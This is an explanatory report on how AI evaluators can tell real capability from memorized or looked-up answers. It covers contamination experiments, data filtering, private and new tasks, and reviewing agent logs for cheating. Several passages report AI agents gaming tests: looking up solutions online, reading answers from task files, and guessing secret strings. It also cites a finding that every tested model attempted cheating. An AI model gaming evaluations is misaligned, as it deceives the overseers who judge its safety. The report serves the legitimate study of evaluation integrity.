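Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test solved hardly more problems than models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no model solved more than 0.04% of them. The models had memorized the text without learning any mathematics that the researchers could detect.

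One hundred copies was a large share of the training data, about 2% for the largest model and about 20% for the smallest. A single copy would make up about 0.00001% of the roughly 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.

Even one copy made the correct solutions easier to predict, though. The researchers fitted a curve to each level of contamination:

L = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

L is the model's average error (−log p) per token of the correct solutions, C is the computing power used in training, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power. C₀ and α set the shape of the curve. E was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 3% and 97% for the next correct token. With a single copy, almost every model had an error below 3.594, the limit of the curve for models trained with no copies. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude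 that one copy can lower error more than unlimited computing power would. This is true only if a curve fitted to five small models continues to hold at any amount of computing power. The single copy also barely changed how many problems the models solved.

Scores also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56, but at 1 they fell by a factor of about 2 in models trained on ten copies or fewer, and by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. The drop was largest on long solutions. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400.

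A model that recites a solution without understanding it can't recover from a wrong token. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, the model completes a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution about 2% of the time. In practice, later tokens were usually easier to predict than earlier ones, so the chance wasn't constant. With enough copies of the solution in the training data and a low temperature, length hardly affected how often the model completed it.

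Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum", which seems too strong a term for a capable model. Random word choices can also disrupt real reasoning, and a model that understands a memorized solution may recover from a slip. A large drop in score at high temperature is a reason to look for memorization but doesn't prove it.

Later training could make contaminated models forget the memorized solutions. When the researchers trained models on up to 16 times as much fresh text, clean models predicted the MATH solutions better, but heavily contaminated ones predicted them worse because the test was now a smaller share of their training data. Training on MATH's separate set of training problems helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and hurt those that had seen more. Yet in 14 of 17 cases, this training made models better at predicting solutions to problems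 with new numbers, so a model's test score can fall even as its ability improves.

These results don't show how contamination affects a large model. Leading models can solve most MATH problems without having memorized them, while the small models tested here could solve almost none. A capable model might gain more from a single copy, because it needs to remember only the key step and can work out the rest. It might also gain less, because it would have solved the problem anyway. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and number of copies, and they acknowledge that the thresholds may differ for larger models.

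*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used models with up to 8 billion parameters and a design that needs less compute. It randomly assigned individual test questions to appear up to 256 times, or not at all, in a single model's training data. Random assignment separates the effect of repetition on memorization from the effect of a question's simplicity. The questions that never appear serve as a control group.

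In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question in the training data raised accuracy on three of the tests. Accuracy on questions with no copies mostly stayed flat, but it fell on a test called WinoGrande. Some WinoGrande questions appeared in training as multiple choice and in the evaluation as fill-in-the-blank, and the models did worse on these than on questions they had never seen. Memorizing a question can therefore lower the score on a new version of it, which someone running a transfer test could mistake for a lack of ability.

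Timing mattered too. When Wei and colleagues inserted the material only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model did not remember it. Finding a test somewhere in the training data is therefore weak evidence that its presence affected the score.

In other conditions, contamination helps with questions the model has not seen. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes further training the open model Olmo 3 on half of a test, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. On MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, whether the model trained on the original questions or on reworded ones. When reworded questions made up about 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

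Scores on related tests mostly didn't rise. The researchers call this "shallow generalization", because the model improves at a particular test without improving at the broader ability the test is supposed to measure. The evidence is weak for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related test, close to the roughly 24% expected from guessing, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The worked solutions could also have taught the model a better way to reason, since a better teacher model produced larger gains.

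This kind of experiment doesn't require training a model from scratch, so a developer could use it on a dangerous-capability test. The developer would train a copy of its finished model further on half of the questions, then measure how much the copy's score improves on each half. This would show roughly how much exposure can inflate the score.

### Reinforcement learning gains that came from a leaked test

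Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many MATH-500 questions from their first 60%, and its score on that test rose even when it received random rewards. Wu and colleagues also showed it only the first 40% of each question. It reproduced the rest word for word 39.2% of the time and gave the right answer 41.2% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the rest only 0.6% of the time. In one example, a related Qwen model was given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and supplied the rest of the question and the correct answer, 7.

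The gains from random rewards had two plausible explanations. The rewards might have helped Qwen recall leaked answers, or Qwen might have been so good at mathematics that almost any further training helped. If the second explanation was right, random rewards should also help on problems that had not leaked.

Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with between 1 and 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained models on 700 problems and kept 300 for testing, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step problems. Exact answers were rare because many had long decimals, so the reward gave partial credit:

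reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the right one. The actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If the right answer is 100 and the model answers 100.4, the reward is about 0.80.

With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Training with random rewards was unstable, and any gains were small and mostly disappeared on the 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Even with correct rewards, Llama never beat the best of 16 attempts by its own original model, so Qwen was probably better at mathematics, but that skill didn't make random rewards useful.

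Random rewards can strengthen recall because of the clipping limit on each update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6 before the limit applies. A memorized token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never stops the token from becoming more probable. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce whatever the model was already likely to write.

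Some of the apparent gain came from Qwen doing much worse in the official chat format than without it. Reinforcement learning largely brought its score back up to the level it already reached without the format.

The experiment is less controlled than one that adds the test to the training data on purpose, because MATH-500 and the arithmetic problems involve different kinds of mathematics and the arithmetic experiment used a different reward. A better test would train two copies of a model, only one of them on MATH-500, and then give both random rewards. Still, the truncated questions make contamination by far the most likely explanation. A dangerous-capability score that rises after reinforcement learning could also reflect better recall, so evaluators should check whether it also rises on new problems.

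### Removing biology from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The strict filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The milder filter was the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let many of them through. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same amount.

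EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the web page for the unfiltered model, points out that all other settings were identical, so differences in the results can show what the filtering caused. Its scores differ slightly from those in the paper:

| Test | No filter | Milder filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, the 868 questions with fewer shortcuts | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, no visible options | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
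| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |

Guessing gives 25% on the first three tests. When it could not see the answer options, the strictly filtered model did no better than guessing, so the unfiltered model's success on that version must have depended on the removed documents. General abilities changed little, so the filter probably did not just make the model worse overall.

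If removing a subject from the training data makes a model lose an ability, that doesn't show that the unfiltered model was reciting. The removal takes away facts that the model could repeat, but also facts that it would need for reasoning. The experiment shows which text the ability depends on, but not how the model uses that text.

An open-book test helps separate knowledge from the ability to use it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. A model trained on filtered data did little better than guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts from the model but left most of its ability to read a passage and find the answer.

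A low closed-book score therefore provides little reassurance about an agent that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such an agent would add little uplift, because its user could run the same search. Their argument is reasonable for questions that a single abstract can answer, but less convincing for long procedures, where a model may help with more than finding facts. The open-book test didn't measure that kind of help, so it doesn't show whether the filtered models could provide it.

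Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above guessing:

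(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model knew so little that there wasn't much to remove.

Anthropic's study also shows how a removal experiment can fail. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than the others the researchers compared at sorting artificial documents into harmful and harmless. But when they used it as a second check on documents that another classifier had flagged, filtering slightly raised the score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents. If filtering doesn't change a score, the model may not have needed the harmful text, or the filter may have missed it.

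A filter can also miss a relevant sentence in a document about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

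Filtering had more effect on larger models. The largest model trained without medical tokens, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Removal experiments on small models may therefore understate how much larger models depend on the missing text, although even the largest model tested was far smaller than the best models.

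### Tracing an answer to training documents

Training a new model to test the effect of every document would be far too expensive. An influence function instead estimates how the probability of an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more:

influence of document z ≈ ∇ log p(answer) · H⁻¹ · ∇ log p(z)

The term ∇ log p(z) is the direction in which the model's parameters move when it trains on document z, and ∇ log p(answer) is the direction that makes the answer more probable. H describes how sharply the training error curves as the parameters change. If the two directions broadly agree after adjustment for this curvature, training on the document made the answer more likely. H is too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

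In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) applied this method to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents. For simple mathematics questions it usually didn't, and the influential documents tended to show how to solve similar problems, for instance with a formula or code. The same documents were often influential for several questions of the same type. This suggests the models had learned procedures from the documents rather than copied the answers. But the researchers searched only a sample of the training data, so they could have missed documents that contained the answers.

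Influence can also be concentrated in a small part of a document. Rathi and Radford cite a 2023 finding by Grosse and colleagues that influence varies substantially from one token to the next. Ranking whole documents by influence may therefore miss an important sentence.

Text matching is faster and simpler. OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool for the open OLMo models, searches trillions of training tokens within seconds for long passages that appear word for word in a model's answer. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model copied it, since common phrases appear in many documents. The tool also misses paraphrases. Researchers could check either method by removing the documents it identifies, retraining a small model and seeing whether the answer changes.

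### When memorized facts support generalization

A model can also generalize from what it has memorized. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught models invented facts, such as who a fictional person's mother was. They replaced the word for the relationship with a meaningless symbol, so that the models could learn only which names went together. They then trained the models on ordinary questions about some of the facts, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and tested them on the remaining facts and on new wordings of the questions.

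The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 invented facts about authors. The researchers trained the model on one form of question about 50 of the facts, and the last column shows its accuracy when they worded the question differently.

| Passes through the facts | Facts memorized | Correct on new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

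The model generalized better when it had memorized the facts more thoroughly. After 20 passes, practice on just one fact was enough for it to answer 76% of the newly worded questions. It could also answer in languages the researchers hadn't used for the practice, and it didn't give the memorized names in response to unrelated questions. The general pattern held for eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

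This is a modest kind of generalization, close to paraphrase on the scale from recall to a new method. The models connected a new question to a stored fact but didn't have to solve a new problem. Such generalization also doesn't always happen. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues found that models trained on paraphrased biographies could answer new kinds of questions about the people in them, but models trained on paraphrased questions from a general-knowledge test couldn't answer the originals.

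A model may fail a dangerous-capability test even though it has stored the relevant facts, because it hasn't learned to use them to answer the evaluator's questions. A user who can train the model further might fix this with a handful of examples. Before evaluators conclude that a model lacks the knowledge, they should train it on some harmless questions of the same form and test it again.

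## Tasks whose answers cannot be looked up

Most evaluators don't control a model's training data, but they can choose tasks whose answers probably aren't in it. They can keep the tasks private, write them after the model's training cutoff, or use problems that nobody has solved. If an agent has internet access, they also have to prevent it from looking up the answers or detect when it does.

### Private tasks

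If evaluators keep a task and its answer off the web, a model can't have memorized a published copy and can't find one during the test. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, has two sets of private tasks. It uses the first for a competition, and very few people have access to it. It tests commercial models on the second, which it calls "semi-private" because it has to send the tasks to the companies' servers and some could leak. The companies must agree not to keep the tasks, and ARC Prize releases a new version of the test about once a year. It doesn't let the models search the web, because a search could expose a private task. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best scores it reports come only from these two sets.

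ARC Prize also compares models' scores on its semi-private and public tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also shrinks when a model gets close to 100% on both, and the two sets may not be equally hard. On ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, the public tasks are harder, so ARC Prize expects models to do better on the semi-private ones even without a leak.

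Keeping test tasks secret does not hide their format. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 discloses that Anthropic trained the model on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, including the public test set, and then reported its score on the semi-private set. This broke no rule, since ARC Prize lets anyone use the public tasks, but the score measures how well the model handles new tasks of a kind it has practiced, and it may be higher than it would be without that practice. Companies that sell training data could go further by studying the public examples and writing thousands of similar tasks. They might need only a few published samples from a private hacking test to learn which kinds of flaws to cover.

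Private tasks also lose value with use, even if nobody leaks them. Suppose a developer runs 20 versions of a model on a private test of 100 questions, and each version has a true success rate of 50%. If the results are independent, the best version will score about 59% on average, through luck. A developer who releases that version and reports its score overstates its ability, even without having seen the questions. ARC Prize tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool.

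Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at how 60 text benchmarks had aged. They measured saturation, which is the loss of a test's power to distinguish the best models:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / (standard error of that difference)

S is close to 1 when the differences between the top five models' scores can't be distinguished from noise. A test counted as highly saturated if S was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 tests met that threshold. Private tests were no less likely to be saturated than public ones. Older tests were somewhat more likely to be saturated (55% of those more than five years old, compared with 43% of those from the past two years), but this trend was not statistically significant.

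The finding about private tests is weak because only four of the 60 were private. Even the best possible result for privacy, with none of the four saturated, would not have been convincing in a simple count, because it would occur 7% of the time if private tests saturated at the overall rate of 48%. The finding that larger tests are less saturated follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and a larger R. Akhtar and colleagues reduced this effect but did not remove it.

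Saturation is also different from contamination. Models can bunch together at the top of a test because they memorized it, because they trained on similar tasks, or because they all have the ability it tests. So the study isn't evidence that private tests fail to prevent memorization, but it does suggest that keeping a test private won't keep it useful for ranking models. Ranking matters less for dangerous capabilities, because if five models all score 95% on a sound private test, all five are a concern.

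### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game and that the leading AI models scored under 1%. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
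|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores come from two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

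The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface, and a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted setup uses the features a company has built for long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes older parts of the conversation.

ARC Prize began reporting both after a disagreement with OpenAI, whose earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the standard setup. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* says that setup lowered the score by throwing away the model's reasoning and cutting off the oldest part of the conversation as the game went on. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which its products provide. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific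 settings makes comparisons fair.

The standard score is probably better for comparing companies, but the adapted score is more relevant to a dangerous-capability test because a malicious user would have the full product. At its "low" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one, so an evaluator who had run only the standard setup would have badly underestimated the model.

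Look-up doesn't explain the gap between the setups, because ARC Prize doesn't turn on web search. Memorization is also an unlikely explanation, because the scores are for semi-private games. In addition, Astra made up a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. It would have had little use for these notes if it had been reciting a stored solution.

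Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. But the humans were members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for experience with puzzles, while developers could have trained their models on the public games or on imitations of them. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one entrant in the ARC-AGI-3 competition found results on the public games to be an unreliable guide to the leaderboard. Practice on those games may therefore carry over only partly, though one entrant's remark is weak evidence.

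ARC Prize considers Astra's result real progress towards generalization but not proof of human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A model that can master an unfamiliar game in a few dozen moves may still do badly when an experiment fails for a reason that nobody in the laboratory can see.

### Tasks newer than the model

A task written after a model's training cutoff can't have been in its training data, so the evaluator can publish it for others to check. OpenAI's second hacking test for Astra used such tasks, as did the mathematics test that exposed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's memorization.

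Using problems published after a model's training cutoff prevents retrieval only if the cutoff applies to all of the training data, and it may not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the model trained on public web pages up to May 2025. It also trained on data from contractors, other companies, users who had agreed to it, and Anthropic itself, and the card gives no cutoff date for these sources. The model was released in February 2026, so a problem published in the autumn of 2025 could have entered its training data through a contractor who had copied it from the web.

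An answer can also be older than the task. Open-source programmers sometimes publish a fix before anyone announces the flaw, and an examiner may reuse an old question with new numbers. A task's recent date doesn't rule out approximate retrieval either.

Evaluators can look for recall by comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its cutoff. The calculation is the same as for rewritten questions, except that an older model, one that trained before either set existed, takes the place of the experts. Suppose the new model solves 80% of 100 older flaws and 60% of 20 newer ones, while the older model solves 50% and 45%. The excess drop is then:

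(80 − 60) − (50 − 45) = 15 percentage points

With so few newer flaws, the standard error is about 17 points, so the drop could easily be chance. Recent tasks often have this problem because there are never many of them. They also become less useful over time, since the next model may have trained on them. An evaluator who wants to track progress over several years needs a steady supply of new tasks and a way to keep them equally hard.

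### Agents that look up the answer

Even if a task is recent, an agent that can search the web may find the answer. Hamin and Edelman found in logs from CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, that models succeeded by looking up the answer in at least 0.3% of attempts on the Cybench hacking puzzles and at least 0.1% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified.

The averages are low partly because most of the models never did this successfully. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 did, so their combined rate must have been higher than 0.3%. They were also among the newest and most capable models tested. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran each model once on 498 tasks, and only o3 succeeded this way, on two tasks. In one, it downloaded the current version of the function it was supposed to repair. CAISI had left the internet connection on so that agents could install the software they needed.

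Some answers were already inside the test. Agents found the solution to one Cybench puzzle in a configuration file that came with the task. SWE-bench Verified tasks can include the project's edit history, and Claude Opus 4 sometimes read edits made after the date at which the task was set, though CAISI found no case in which it read the fix itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that every model it tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time.

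Evaluators can't turn off the web for some tests. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that an agent has to answer by searching, so the evaluator has to separate legitimate searches from ones that find the test's own answers. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp score of Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check flagged 11 problems that a team of agents running the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and ran those problems again. The agents still solved 8 of the 11, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

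Anthropic was right to rerun the problems, because a model that looks up an answer may also be able to work it out properly. Marking all 11 as wrong would have given a score of 85.94%, which is probably too low. Anthropic did mark flagged problems as wrong in the single-agent version, where the check flagged three more. That lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%, and nobody knows how many of the three the agent could have solved without the leak. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 problems in the team version and reran them without the leaks, but that model solved only 5.

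A quarter of a percentage point hardly matters on a test of web search, but looked-up answers could change scores more on a small dangerous-capability test. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a single looked-up answer adds 2.5 percentage points to a model's score.

### Restricting the network

The obvious way to stop agents from looking up answers is to cut off their internet access. CAISI now runs programming tests fully offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In hacking tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit approved websites.

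Hacking tests get this exception because agents often have legitimate uses for the web. They mostly use it to install software, but they also read manuals, and some consulted FactorDB, an online database of known prime factorizations, to solve cryptography puzzles. Using FactorDB is also a form of look-up, but a real attacker would do the same. A fully offline test can therefore underestimate how much a model would help with a known threat, because the model's user would also have the web. The offline result is better evidence of whether a model can discover attacks by itself.

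The exception also leaves a gap. One way o3 obtained repaired code on SWE-bench Verified was by installing a newer version of a package. An agent in a hacking test could similarly install the repaired version of a vulnerable program and compare it with the original to find the flaw. Evaluators can close this gap by supplying a frozen copy of each package from before the repair, although this takes work for every task.

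Clear rules help as well. CAISI had never told the models that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions, so some of what it calls cheating may have come from a reasonable reading of the task. Its old rule for CVE-Bench, the test of attacks on known server flaws, was too strict. It prohibited looking up any further details of the flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and study it. The new rule allows this but prohibits reading published analyses or attacks. Someone still has to enforce the rules, because otherwise the models that ignore them get the best scores.

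### Reading the logs

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how it used other AI models to do most of the log review, because there were too many logs for people to read. Three reviewer models each received the full log, a list of known kinds of cheating with examples, the official score and the intended solution. They reported anything suspicious with a confidence from 1 to 10, and the system flagged a log if the average confidence was at least 5. Staff checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

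Without the intended solution, the reviewers raised many false alarms, especially on hacking puzzles, where the secret answer can be hidden in many places. Evaluators who use this method therefore have to store the solutions so that a reviewer model can read them but the tested model and web scrapers cannot.

Automatic review can miss cases. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with web access on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, it blocked a list of websites and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every log. People checked only the logs that Sonnet flagged. Anthropic later lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0% because a better review had found three more cases that the first review missed.

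Reviewers can tell from a log that a model opened a web page with the answer, but they need other methods to tell whether it remembered the answer from training. If an agent writes a working attack on its first attempt without searching, it may be very skilled or it may be recalling an attack from training, and the log will look much the same.

Reading transcripts can also show why a score is too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 logs that found refusals and faulty tools.

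### Discoveries as evidence

If nobody has solved a problem, a model cannot memorize or look up the answer. A solution is therefore strong evidence that the model, or the people working with it, did more than retrieve a stored answer.

A failure is much less informative than a success, since the problem may be impossible or far beyond any human expert. Companies also tend to announce successes without saying how many problems the model tried, so readers can't distinguish one success in ten attempts from one in ten thousand, which would imply a very different level of ability. Discoveries can show that a model sometimes succeeds, but ordinary tests are better for measuring how often.

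Previously unknown software flaws are the most directly relevant discoveries for hacking. Astra's two zero-days are one example, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview could also find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. An unknown flaw can still closely resemble a known one, for instance if programmers fix a mistake in one part of a program but miss it elsewhere. Experts can judge how far a model has generalized by finding the most similar published flaw and checking how much the model had to adapt what was already known about it.

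Cryptography has produced some of the clearest examples. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

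The HAWK result is easier for outsiders to check than the AES result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a theoretical speed-up that nobody can test by running it. A computer-checked proof can help because software verifies every step, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one, since the software would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

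On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are as old as the methods themselves. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery as new and valid. The models are therefore very unlikely to have recalled a published attack.

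It is less clear how much the models did by themselves. The companies have not named the algorithms or published the methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the models invented a new technique or applied an old one where nobody had thought to try it. They also have not described how the researchers and the models divided the work. These questions hardly matter to the people who run the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI say there is no immediate threat to the public, but both are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

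People can dispute where a method came from even when the result is public and certainly correct. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working for about a hundred years. The proof therefore shows what a very large team of agents can do, which may be much more than an ordinary user could get from one.

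The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen this work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

What the proof shows about the model depends on whose account of the method's origin is right. If the agents came up with the method, they produced a major new idea. If someone at OpenAI had heard of the approach and pointed them towards it, they carried out a person's very difficult plan. If the idea came from Buckmaster's prompts, the model retrieved the method, even though the answer didn't yet exist anywhere. Checking the proof can't distinguish these possibilities, because it would be equally correct in all three cases. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing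 the agents' instructions and dated logs to show mathematicians where the central idea first appeared.

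## Combining the checks in one evaluation

Each check rules out only some explanations for a high score, so an evaluator has to combine several that rule out different ones. In the table, a false alarm means that a check suggests retrieval or a shortcut when the model has the ability, and a miss means that it fails to detect a misleading score.

| Check | Question it answers | Access needed | Explanation it removes | Typical false alarm | Typical miss | Cost |
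|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched variants | Does the score hold when details change? | The model's answers | Recall of particular answers | The variants are harder for everyone | A stored template covers the variants | Moderate: experts write and check the items |
| Counterbalancing | Does an irrelevant feature drive the score? | The model's answers | The shortcut in question | A careless slip looks like a bias | A shortcut nobody thought of | Low |
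| Hiding the question | Do the options give the answer away? | The model's answers | Cues in the options | The model knows which option is true | Cues in the question itself | Low |
| Searching the training data | Was the test in the data? | The training data | Exposure to copies | A harmless shared passage | Paraphrases and translations | Low for the developer, impossible for most others |
| Token probabilities | Does the model find the text too predictable? | Token probabilities | Memorized wording | Common phrases | Reworded text, reasoning models | Low |
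| Completing the question | Can the model reproduce the test? | The model's answers | Memorized wording | An ending that anyone could guess | A remembered answer in new words | Low |
| Adding or removing training data | Did the material raise the score? | The ability to train models | Exposure as the cause | The removal damages other knowledge | Effects that appear only in larger models | Very high |
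| New or private tasks | Can the model succeed without a published answer? | The model's answers and its training cutoff | Memorized answers | The new tasks are harder | Leaks and close relatives of old tasks | High, and it recurs |
| Offline run and log review | Did the model find the answer during the test? | Control of the test and its logs | Look-up | Cutting the connection breaks a legitimate tool | Answers left in the test's own files | Moderate |

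### Why history and behavior are separate questions

Evaluators can use training-data searches, token probabilities and completion tests to look for signs that the model met the test in training. With variants, counterbalancing and hidden questions, they can see how the model's score changes when they change the test.

Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because whether a published attack was in a model's training data doesn't determine whether the model passes the variants.

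If an exposed model does much worse on variants, recall probably explains part of its original score. If there is no sign of exposure and the model scores about as well on variants, generalization is the best explanation, though the model may still be filling in a template.

New tasks and offline runs remove the answer before the test instead of looking for traces of it afterwards. In training experiments, researchers change a model's training and measure the effect on its behavior, but hardly anyone can afford to do this for a large model.

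An outside tester who sees only answers can run all the behavioral checks, but needs the developer's help for most of the historical ones.

### A hacking evaluation from design to report

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help someone attack small network programs through known flaws. The company and its numbers are invented.

The evaluators first write down the claim that, given a program's source code and the public description of a flaw in it, the model can write an attack that runs code of the model's choice. They specify that it must succeed on at least half of such flaws, within eight hours each and without web access, because almost any result would be compatible with a claim that lacked these limits.

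They then list the rival explanations. The model might recall published attacks, find them during the test, fool the grader, or use an irrelevant feature to guess which programs have flaws. It might also know one standard technique that works on most of the programs.

From a list of 400 suitable flaws, the evaluators draw 60 at random and prepare four programs for each:

- the original program with the flaw
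- the original program with the flaw repaired
- a variant with the flaw, with new names and rearranged code, on which the published attack no longer works
- the same variant with the flaw repaired

The evaluators don't tell the model which copies have been repaired. It gets credit for an original or a variant only if it attacks the flawed copy and correctly reports that the repaired one is safe from that attack. A model that does nothing or always claims success scores zero. The evaluators also counterbalance file length and date, so that the flawed copy is the longer file exactly half the time and has the later date exactly half the time.

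To prove that an attack works, the model has to return a random string that the evaluators change for each run. This precaution is needed because models try to guess. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked on the Cybench hacking puzzles tried at least once to guess the secret string from clues in the task, though none succeeded.

For the human comparison, 40 security specialists each attempt six flaws, three as originals and three as variants, and never see both versions of the same flaw. At eight hours per attempt, the comparison takes up to 1,920 hours of expert time and is by far the most expensive part of the evaluation.

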